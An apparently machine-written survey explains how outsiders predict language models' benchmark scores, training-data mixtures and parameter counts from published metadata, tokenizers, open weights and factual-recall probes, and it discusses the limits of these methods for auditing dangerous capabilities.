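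Much of the gain comes from a better-fitting curve rather than from additional facts. A simple equation using the logarithms of the same two numbers, parameters and tokens, has an error of 8.39 points on MMLU with worked examples, more than twice the trees' error.

For HumanEval, Lambada and MMLU without examples, every feature the procedure selected came from the documentation. The figure of 3.54 for MMLU with examples also relies on a measure of how educational the model's own writing is, so predictions from documentation alone might be slightly worse. The errors may also be somewhat too low, because Liu and colleagues appear to have chosen the features by their effect on the same 92 models. The sample also contains close relatives, such as the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and if one of a pair is in the fitting group, the other is easy to predict. A model from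 an unfamiliar developer would probably be harder.

### What the share of code adds

Apart from scale, the share of code in the training text was among the most useful facts for predicting scores. Models trained on more code did better on HumanEval and worse on Lambada and several tests of everyday reasoning. Liu and colleagues put the best compromise at 15 to 25 percent code. An outsider who learns that a model's training data contained much more code than its competitors' should expect a higher coding score, even if the models are the same size.

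The code may not have caused this difference. Some of the models with the most code, such as Salesforce's CodeGen series, come from teams that set out to build programming tools and may have made other choices to suit that goal. Liu and colleagues therefore trained small models that differed only in their data. Each had 460 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of training text. Code made up 10, 20, 25 or 30 percent of those tokens, depending on the model. By the 6ND estimate, each run took about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a three-thousandth of the compute for Llama 2 7B. Models this small fail most of the tests, so the researchers compared their loss on the correct answers instead of their scores.

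The loss on HumanEval fell from 1.533 with 10 percent code to 1.350 with 20 percent and 1.331 with 25 percent, and did not improve at 30 percent. The loss on Lambada rose from 3.406 to 3.426 over the same range. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the gain in coding is about 13 percent and the decline on Lambada is 0.6 percent, which could be chance with only one run per mixture. None of the runs used less than 10 percent code, so they don't test whether about 8 percent is best for language tasks alone, as the larger analysis suggested.

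A similar experiment on web text was less convincing. Among the 92 models, those whose output looked most like web pages tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. In the new runs, raising the share of web text from 30 to 90 percent lowered accuracy from 28.9 to 28.0 percent, a difference of about seven questions out of 817.

The design details in a configuration file are less informative. After correcting for developers being more likely to release designs that worked well, Liu and colleagues found that the clearest effects averaged between one and three and a half points. The data mixture is therefore usually more useful to an outsider than the architecture, but much harder to find.

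### Using known scores to predict unknown ones

Developers that withhold a model's size usually still publish its scores on standard tests. Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that these scores imply a lot about the model's scores on other tests. They took the scores of 77 base models (models that have been through only the main training run) on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted averages of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. One average, which they interpreted as general ability, captured nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97 percent. These three numbers are therefore enough to reconstruct most of a model's eight scores.

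To predict the score on a different test, they fit an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three ability numbers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ruan and colleagues estimate the weights from the test scores of weaker models, then put an untested stronger model's ability numbers into the formula to predict its score.

Training compute predicts benchmark scores less well across developers than within one model family. Within a family, general ability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the line differs between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. Known scores avoid this problem because they already reflect how well the developer used its compute.

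In one test, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of 30 stronger models. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, abilities that earlier researchers had described as emergent, meaning they seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Known scores predicted the results much better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves still predicted well, and because they were already published, the researchers could not have adjusted the method to suit the new results.

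The same method was also tested on two benchmarks of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It used weaker models to accurately predict the results of the best tenth, which were held out. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. The method didn't require compute figures, which were secret for both models. However, two held-out models are very few.

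If a developer publishes several ordinary benchmark scores, withholding the model's size does little to hide its probable score on a new test. But this holds only if the model's abilities are balanced in roughly the same way as those of earlier models. Special training in one skill would break the pattern, and an undisclosed dangerous capability could well be such a skill.

### Predicting the difficulty of a new test

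Sometimes the model is familiar but the test is new. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a language model can predict a score from a written description of the test. Its dataset, EVALCAST, contains 2,290 descriptions from 1,519 papers, each paired with the score that GPT-4 or GPT-4o got. A typical description covers the task, how the questions were collected, how the answers were marked and the instructions given to the model. Park and colleagues removed dataset names and all results from the descriptions. They checked 60 by hand and found that none revealed the score, though some had lost details that would have helped a forecaster.

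On tests from papers published in 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. The linear correlation between its predictions and the real scores was 0.62. Methods based only on finding similar wording in other descriptions did little better than guessing the average.

GPT-5 could have seen some of these results during training, so Park and colleagues also had it predict 79 results from 52 newly released papers before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 could use a search tool, but the researchers discarded any prediction for which it had found the paper itself. Its error on the remaining predictions was 14.1 points, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success.

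Seven doctoral students in the field each made 20 predictions on the same task. Their error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for the average guess on that subset, and GPT-5 did better than the students. The sample is too small to compare people and models in general, but it suggests that experts can't easily tell how hard a test will be by reading about it.

Among GPT-5's 100 largest forecasting errors on tests scored by accuracy, about a third came from predicting scores too close to what random guessing would give. Another third came from underestimating how errors accumulate when a task has several dependent steps. The second mistake matters for dangerous capabilities because many hazardous tasks also have many steps, so a forecaster who makes it will overestimate what the model can do.

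EVALCAST predicts how known models will score on new tests, which is a different problem from predicting the scores of an undisclosed model. It covered only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and researchers had published a great deal about both. The results show that a test's description contains information about how difficult the test will be for a known model, but they don't show that an unknown model's ability can be predicted from the model's own description. The method could still help when the developer of a familiar model has left a test out of its documentation.

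### Predicting a score and predicting an order

GPT-5 was better at ordering tests by difficulty than at predicting the scores themselves. Park and colleagues compared pairs of subsets from the same dataset, keeping the model, instructions and scoring the same, and checked whether the subset with the higher predicted score also had the higher actual score. GPT-5 did much better than chance, especially when the actual scores were far apart. The prediction error of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, was only four or five points larger than GPT-5's, but its share of correctly ordered pairs was nearly 20 percentage points lower.

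Predicting the order of scores is easier than predicting the scores themselves because shared errors cancel out. If a forecaster predicts 70 and 60 and the real scores are 50 and 40, both predictions are 20 points too high but the order is right. But when the real scores are close, small errors can reverse the order, as when a forecaster predicts 51 and 50 and the real scores are 50 and 51.

The average prediction error for the 92 open models is 3.54 points on MMLU and 6.93 on HumanEval. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the predictions would put two models whose real scores differ by 10 points in the right order roughly 94 percent of the time on MMLU and 79 percent on HumanEval. For models five points apart, the figures fall to 79 and 66 percent. Documented facts are therefore quite reliable for separating strong models from weak ones, but often not enough to tell which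 of two close competitors is better.

Even the real ranking of models can be uncertain, which limits how accurately predictions from metadata can be checked. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries to forecast the ranking of 18 reasoning models from six families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers had to leave out a 14-billion-parameter version of Ministral because it scored below its 3-billion-parameter sibling on some benchmarks. They attributed this to a fault in their own set-up or to results that others could not reproduce.

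### Post-trained models

Liu and colleagues left out models that had been through post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. Nearly all commercial models go through it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied post-trained models using the scores of about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. They estimated a ceiling, the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed, rather than predicting each model's score.

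For models pre-trained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimated ceiling is 83 percent on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 42 percent on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Zhang and colleagues fitted the ceilings on older models and checked them on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent.

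The ceiling based on compute missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, a modest improvement on the 3.6 points for a single ceiling applied to all models. A ceiling also doesn't show how far below it a particular model scores. And it is set so that one model in fifty scores above it, which is a problem for anyone looking for exceptional models.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 3 percent for the earliest models in their data to 94 percent for the latest. Since the size was the same, the change came from better data and training methods. On MMLU-Pro, the ceiling for the same size rose from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear advantage. An outsider can therefore infer something useful about a model's general knowledge from its size alone, but almost nothing about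 its mathematical ability without also knowing its release date.

Among dangerous capabilities, recalling facts about pathogens is probably more like general knowledge, while finding flaws in software is probably more like mathematics, because a developer can check automatically whether an attempt worked and train the model on the successes. If this is right, a model's size and training token count would predict its biological knowledge better than its hacking ability, but nobody seems to have tested it.

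### Forecasts for agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted capabilities closer to dangerous ones. They relied on release dates because most frontier developers no longer disclosed training compute, and a developer can't hide the release date of a public model. They used the dates to predict the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores.

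Several methods of predicting benchmark scores were tested on 38 existing models. For frontier models, the typical error was 9.5 points when predicting from release date and Arena rating, and 11.9 points when predicting directly from compute. Release date probably did well because it reflects improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute. Each comparison included few frontier models, so the difference may not hold up.

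The same work shows how much scores depend on elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software faults, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the tasks with Pimpale and colleagues' simple set of tools, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2 percent. This 29-point gap is far larger than the errors in most of the studies above and is unrelated to the facts in the model card. A forecaster has to decide whose tools a model will have before predicting what it can do.

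In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published a forecast that in January 2026 the best agents, with good tools, would score 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 66 percent on Cybench, a set of 40 computer security exercises. According to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*, that model, released in November 2025, scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time. The SWE-bench forecast was therefore about six points too high.

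The forecast for Cybench was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that a model would first score 90 percent in December 2026, with a 95 percent interval starting that April. According to *Cybench*, an unofficial web summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89 percent of the exercises on average. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 exercises, but the model would have scored 78 percent even if it had failed the other five every time. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved all 35.

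They had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they didn't account for models that use more computation to reason before answering. They also noted that few people had tried hard to get good results on Cybench, so the scores they fitted were probably below what the models of the time could do. The large error was an underestimate of the more dangerous skill, though two benchmarks can't show a general tendency.

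### How far this carries over to dangerous capabilities

The most accurate predictions come from conditions that frontier models don't meet. Liu and colleagues studied only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The N in the 6ND estimate has to be 37 billion, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion would make the estimate 18 times too high.

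Regression trees also can't extrapolate. If the highest dividing line in a tree is at 60 billion parameters, the tree predicts the same score for a model with 70 billion as for one with a trillion. Liu and colleagues say their method is reliable only within the range of their data, which reaches about 100 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The largest current models are well outside that range.

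The biggest obstacle may be the lack of scores to learn from. Liu and colleagues had results from between 82 and 92 models for each benchmark. No comparable set of scores exists for dangerous capabilities, because few developers publish the results of risk tests. Park and colleagues had just 63 examples in their safety category, with an average error of 15.8 points. Safety benchmarks also often test whether a model refuses a request, not whether it could carry it out. Auditors could produce the missing scores by testing open models themselves. Ruan and colleagues found that results from 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough to fit their curves, though only for ordinary skills.

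Developers can also change a hazardous ability without changing the facts that the predictions rely on. Removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data might make a model much less dangerous while barely changing its size, token count or ordinary benchmark scores. Adding a small amount of specialised training could make it much more dangerous, again with little change in those figures.

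Even a fairly accurate prediction would leave a lot of doubt near a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Suppose the predicted score on a hazardous test is 60, the threshold is 70, and the prediction errors follow a bell curve and are as large as those for HumanEval. The model then has about a one in eight chance of being above the threshold. An auditor with limited time could reasonably test other models first, but the developer could not use this prediction to justify skipping the test.

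## What tokenizers and published weights reveal about training data

The mix of text a model was trained on, especially the share of code, helps predict its scores, but developers seldom publish it. Many do publish their tokenizers, even for closed models, and researchers have found ways to infer from a tokenizer what text it was built from.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Nearly all current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to build their token vocabularies. The algorithm splits a large sample of text into words and the words into bytes, which are single letters in plain English text. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it appears, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, often between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens.

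Suppose the whole text consists of "the" ten times, "then" four times, "hen" three times and "ten" twice.

| Round | Counts of neighbouring pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h+e 17, t+h 14, e+n 9, t+e 2 | he |
| 2 | t+he 14, he+n 7, e+n 2, t+e 2 | the |
| 3 | the+n 4, he+n 3, e+n 2, t+e 2 | then |

The count for e+n drops from 9 to 2 after the first round because the "e" in "then" and "hen" now belongs to the token "he". Only "ten" still contains a separate "e" followed by "n".

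To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "hen" becomes "he" and "n". The published tokenizer therefore has to preserve the order, which shows which pairs were more frequent. In this example, the order shows that "h" came before "e" at least as often as "t" came before "h". If the text had also contained "bath" five times, t+h would have had a count of 19 and "th" would have been the first new token.

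### Working back from merge order to the mixture

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the published order of a tokenizer's merges to estimate how much of its training text came from each language or type of source. The researchers collected sample text for each category, then calculated which proportions would produce that order.

An invented example with two categories, English and code, shows how this works. Programmers indent their lines, so code contains many double spaces.

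| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 0 | 40 |
| h+e | 20 | 10 |
| Semicolon, then a line break | 0 | 30 |

If a fraction c of the text is code, then per thousand characters, double spaces occur 40c times, the semicolon pair occurs 30c times, and h+e occurs 20(1 − c) + 10c times, or 20 − 10c. If the tokenizer's first merge is the double space, it must be at least as frequent as h+e, so 40c is at least 20 − 10c and c is at least 0.4. If the second merge is h+e, it must be at least as frequent as the semicolon pair, so 20 − 10c is at least 30c and c is at most 0.5. Together, these two merges imply that code makes up between 40 and 50 percent of the text.

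For any number of categories, each merge gives the inequality

α₁c₁(m) + α₂c₂(m) + … ≥ α₁c₁(p) + α₂c₂(p) + …

where α₁, α₂ and so on are the unknown shares, m is the pair that the algorithm merged at that step, and p is any other pair. The c's are the pairs' counts in each sample after all the earlier merges. A real tokenizer supplies tens of thousands of merges, each with a great many competing pairs. The samples are not the developer's actual text, so some of the inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues allow each to fail by some amount and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that make the total failure as small as possible.

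They tested this on tokenizers they had trained themselves on random mixtures, 100 for each type of mixture. Converted from their mean squared errors into percentage points, the typical errors were:

| Mixture | Random guess | Best simpler method | Merge order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
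| Web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

The simpler methods count how many tokens seem to belong to each category, or measure how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category's text. Languages are the easiest to separate because they have different words. English books and web pages mostly share a vocabulary and differ only in how often they use each word.

These tests were easier than real cases because the samples came from the same collections as the tokenizers' training text. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points. That is still far better than guessing, but the decimal places in estimates for commercial tokenizers are not very reliable.

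### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

The same method gave these percentages for tokenizers that companies had published by 2024. Some of the English figures are the remainder after subtracting the other two columns.

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5, also used for GPT-4 | 34.2 | 62.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
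| Llama, also used for Llama 2 | 49.1 | 19.2 | 31.7 |
| Early Claude | 38.8 | 57.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemma | 45.7 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.1 | 18.3 | 46.6 |

Some of this is visible in the merge order, without calculation. The merge of a semicolon with a line break comes 25th in GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 52nd in GPT-4o's, which fits the lower share of code in the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer. The word "self", which is common in Python code, is among the first 50 merges in Claude's tokenizer.

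The estimates can be checked where developers have described their data. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages filtered to be in English, which matches the estimate of 99 percent English. The tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an open model, was trained on a public collection called the Pile, and the estimate for it is broadly consistent with the Pile's contents. The estimate of 39 percent non-English text for GPT-4o agrees with OpenAI's announcement that the model was better at other languages. The estimate of 57.5 percent code for Claude was new information, since Anthropic had disclosed very little about its data, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

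### Was a particular dataset included?

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) asked whether a tokenizer's training text included a particular dataset, which could matter in a lawsuit over copied text. They treated each of 4,133 websites, with about 1.7 million pages in total, as a dataset. They trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites, then tried to tell which sites were in that half.

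Their best method uses 96 comparison tokenizers, usually called shadow tokenizers, which they trained on other random selections of sites. Only some of these selections include the site being tested. A shop might repeat an unusual product name on every page, for example, so that the name becomes a token only when the shop's pages are in the training text. The method collects such tokens and checks whether the target tokenizer shares more of them with the shadow tokenizers trained on the site or with those trained without it.

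The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen included site gets a higher score than a randomly chosen excluded one. Guessing gives 0.5. The method reached 0.693 for tokenizers with 80,000 tokens and 0.771 for those with 200,000, so the larger vocabularies that are now common reveal more. A method that takes less computation and needs only one comparison tokenizer reached 0.740. Comparing the order of merges did no better than guessing, because one website hardly changes the overall order. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) write in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* that merge order can reveal the coarse composition of the text, while rare tokens reveal whether it included a particular dataset.

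At a threshold that wrongly flags only 1 percent of excluded sites, the best method flags 34.6 percent of the included ones in the largest vocabulary. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 35. If half of the candidate sites were in the training text, a flagged site has a 97 percent chance of being one of them, but if only one in a hundred was, the chance is 26 percent. The lack of a flag is weak evidence that a site was excluded. Its likelihood ratio is about 0.66, which lowers a 50 percent probability of inclusion only to 40 percent.

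Larger datasets are easier to detect. The method found 62.5 percent of sites with 800 to 1,200 pages, at the same rate of false alarms. Repetition also makes detection easier. When Tong and colleagues inserted an invented five-letter string 40 times into a single document, the method detected that document every time. A small source full of unusual, repeated strings can therefore be easier to detect than a much larger one written in ordinary language.

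None of these rates come from commercial tokenizers, because outsiders don't know which datasets they were trained on. Tong and colleagues could only show that commercial vocabularies differ a good deal from each other, so they probably contain distinctive tokens as well. The method also requires a copy of the suspected dataset, so it cannot discover a private one.

### Usernames and spam in the vocabulary

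Some tokens are odd enough to point to a source by themselves. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3 contained "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. Tong and colleagues mention another Reddit name, "davidjl", in OpenAI's later tokenizers. A username becomes a token only if it appears very often in the text used to build the tokenizer, so that text must have included Reddit pages or copies of them. When users typed "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models often failed to repeat it and produced something unrelated. Researchers call these glitch tokens, and the usual explanation is that the name was common in the tokenizer's training text but rare or absent in the model's training text.

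After GPT-4o's release in May 2024, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from pornography and gambling sites. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that six experts labeled all of GPT-4o's tokens of more than two Chinese characters, over 1,600 in total. They classified 46.6 percent as polluted, including 459 gambling phrases and 219 pornographic ones. The corresponding figure was 1 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17 percent for DeepSeek's.

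Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so BPE can merge a whole phrase into one token if spam pages repeat it often enough. Small, repetitive sources can therefore have a large effect on the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues estimated frequency from a token's position in the vocabulary, since earlier tokens are usually more common. They concluded that pages related to one adult film actress made up about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. Hayase and colleagues estimated that Chinese made up only 0.8 percent of the text used to train the tokenizer. There is no ground truth for either estimate, but if both are right, those pages were about 0.004 percent of the whole and could still be detected from the vocabulary.

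An absence of odd tokens is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary and suggest that its training text may have been cleaner. But Hayase and colleagues estimate that the text used to train its tokenizer contained almost no Chinese, so Chinese spam had little chance of becoming tokens whether or not the text was clean.

Readers can also infer too much from a few vocabulary entries. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that two of the prominent tokens unrelated to spam are "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China", and cites them as a sign that a significant portion of the data came from state-controlled media. Both phrases are also common in textbooks, legal documents and encyclopaedias, so their likelihood ratio for state media is probably not much above 1.

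### What gpt-oss revealed about GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The model card doesn't identify the sources of the training data. The card, as quoted in Willison's *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, describes a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, focused on science, coding and general knowledge, which OpenAI filtered for safety. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the online version of the card, the tokenizer is GPT-4o's with some extra tokens for a new chat format. GPT-5 also uses GPT-4o's vocabulary.

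This overlap let an outside researcher use the open weights to study a closed model. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Lennart Finke examined gpt-oss's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks numbers that the training data doesn't push back up. Finke therefore expected tokens that never occurred in training to have very small embeddings. He found about 936 embeddings that small, nearly all for reserved markers or bytes that valid text can't contain. Many of the largest non-English embeddings belonged to Chinese spam phrases.

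Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings and asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate each one four times. All the models recognised a phrase meaning "watch explicit videos for free" but failed on many of the others. A model receives each of these phrases as a single unit, so it cannot work out the meaning from the characters. A correct translation therefore almost certainly means that the token appeared in the model's training data. Finke concludes that GPT-5's training data contained phrases from adult websites.

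The translations are much better evidence than the sizes of the embeddings. A reader of Finke's post objected that many factors affect an embedding's size, and that the argument about weight decay depends on training details that OpenAI may not have disclosed. It is also uncertain where the phrases came from. Models were more likely to recognise phrases with more GitHub search results, with a correlation of 0.448. Some GitHub projects contain spam, and others contain lists of phrases for moderators to block, so a model could have learned a pornographic phrase from a list meant to filter out pornography. But phrases common on GitHub may simply be common everywhere.

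### The tokenizer's text and the model's text

Inferring a capability from a tokenizer requires assuming that the model was trained on text similar to the tokenizer's training text. Developers have good reasons to make the two similar, since a tokenizer that suits the data encodes it more compactly. But they don't always do so, as the training mixture Meta published for the first Llama clearly shows.

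| Type of text | Meta's figure for the model | Estimate for the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82 | 11.3 (English only) |
| Code | 4.5 | 19.2 |
| Books | 4.5 | 23.1 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5 | 6.7 (English only) |
| Academic papers | 2.5 | 8.0 |

The estimate also puts languages other than English at 31.7 percent, although Meta described the data as mainly English and mentioned other languages only in connection with Wikipedia. These differences are far larger than the errors in the controlled tests, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture than the model. Using the tokenizer's share of code to estimate the model's would have produced a figure about four times the actual share.

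Developers also copy tokenizers from each other. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 more, so most of its merge list reflects OpenAI's text. By the same method, the text behind the added merges was 48.5 percent non-English, but according to Meta's technical report, Llama 3's training data was only about 8 percent multilingual. Meta evidently added the merges to fill a gap in OpenAI's vocabulary, so they overrepresent what that vocabulary lacked. Tong and colleagues note that ChatGLM, a Chinese model, also uses OpenAI's tokenizer.

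Glitch tokens are evidence of the same gap inside a single company. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain long Chinese tokens, some ordinary and some polluted. It explained 88 percent of the ordinary tokens correctly but only 43.7 percent of the polluted ones, and it could repeat only 54.2 percent of the polluted ones. OpenAI may have built the tokenizer on uncleaned text, then trained the model on cleaned text. Zhang and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the spam was in the main training data but not in the data for later stages. Finke's results suggest a mixture, since GPT-5 recognised some of the phrases but not others. A specialised term in the vocabulary therefore doesn't prove that the model understands it, and the model may still understand a term that isn't there, because it can read any word as a sequence of shorter tokens.

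### From training data to a capability

Even a correct estimate of the model's training data would support only broad conclusions. Language ability is the easiest to infer, because languages are easy to separate and a model needs text in a language to learn it. Yet a small share of text in a language does not show that the model is weak in it. GPT-4's tokenizer was trained on text that was about 3 percent non-English, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of 26 languages on a translated version of MMLU, a general knowledge exam, than GPT-3.5 did in English.

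Dangerous skills are narrower than languages, so their training data is harder to detect. If a third of the text is code, the model can probably program, but that share doesn't show whether the code included many examples of attacks on software. A billion tokens of specialised technical text, roughly ten thousand books, would make up 0.007 percent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Data mixture inference had a typical error of 1.3 percentage points when estimating types of source, nearly 200 times as much, so it could not detect an addition that small. Distinctive tokens might reveal the text if the developer had also used it to train the tokenizer, but only to someone who already had the text and thought to test for it.

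The tokenizer also contains almost no information about later training stages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a separate stage for reasoning and tool use, but OpenAI used the same tokenizer throughout. The extra tokens for the chat format show that the models use such a format, but not how well they reason. The weights might reveal more. Finke noticed that the English tokens with the largest embeddings were often words common in code and step-by-step reasoning, and suggested that training on coding problems may have come last. That guess relies on embedding size, which is a disputed measure, and even if correct it would not show how well the models learned to code.

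OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 use the same tokenizer, so data mixture inference produces the same estimate for all four. Yet o1 and o3 were further trained to reason at length before answering, which made them much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming. An outsider with only the tokenizer could not have ranked these models, let alone identified a dangerous skill that only one of them had.

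## Estimating the size and training compute of closed models

Size and training compute might distinguish models that share a tokenizer. Frontier developers rarely publish either, so outsiders try to estimate them. Analysts want to know whether a competitor's progress came from a bigger model or better methods, and customers want to know what a model costs to run. Regulators also have a legal reason to estimate compute, because the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

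| What the outsider observes | What it helps to estimate | How wrong the estimate can be |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to obscure factual questions | Total parameters | A factor of about 3 either way, and more for the largest models |
| Guesses at the next word of famous texts | A lower limit on total parameters | The limit may be only a tenth of the true size |
| Scores for every possible next token | The model's width | Nearly exact, but width alone doesn't give size |
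| Price and speed of the service | Parameters, mainly those in use for each token | A factor of 2 or more |
| Reports about chips, time and spending | Training compute | A factor of 3 to 30, depending on the reports |

Only reports about chips, time and spending can give an estimate for an internal model, which has no public interface or price.

### Size from factual recall

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can solve a sum by applying a general rule, but no rule gives the year in which a small museum opened, so the model has to store the year in its weights. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments by other researchers put the capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. This gives a minimum size:

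parameters ≥ (number of facts × bits per fact) / (bits per parameter)

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters could store at most about 2.2 billion such years.

But nobody can test a model on billions of facts, and the answers to 1,400 questions of this kind would fit into about 6,300 parameters. The storage argument therefore only explains why larger models should store a larger number of obscure facts. The size estimates come from comparing closed models with open ones.

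Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven difficulty tiers. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones, and the hard ones come mainly from Wikidata, a public database, and from computer scientists' publication records. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing ability. For example, a question is in the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion doesn't. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

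Li tested 201 models from 27 vendors. The sizes of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, gave this relationship:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score, so a model that scores five points too high appears twice as large as it is.

To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three. The 90 percent prediction band runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2. The worst error was for Nemotron-70B, which Li's method estimated at about 490 billion parameters.

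The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The true uncertainty is wider, because the calibration includes almost no open models above a trillion parameters and the estimate is therefore an extrapolation.

### How scoring rules and refusals change the estimate

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two problems. First, the scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. Small models guess more often than large ones, so this raised their scores most and flattened the line. On a flatter line, the same lead in score corresponds to a much larger model. Second, about 9 percent of the questions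 were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimates for the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

They don't consider 1.5 trillion reliable either. In a reply on the same page, Li said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. Li also listed the results of 12 combinations of scoring rule and reference models, in which the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

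The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. This simplifies the scoring, but the published band still excludes the uncertainty from choosing one scoring rule over another. Picking the rule that best fits the open models doesn't solve this problem. Sturgeon and Chan tried a small penalty that fitted the open models slightly better than the original rule, but the sizes it gave for closed models seemed quite low to them.

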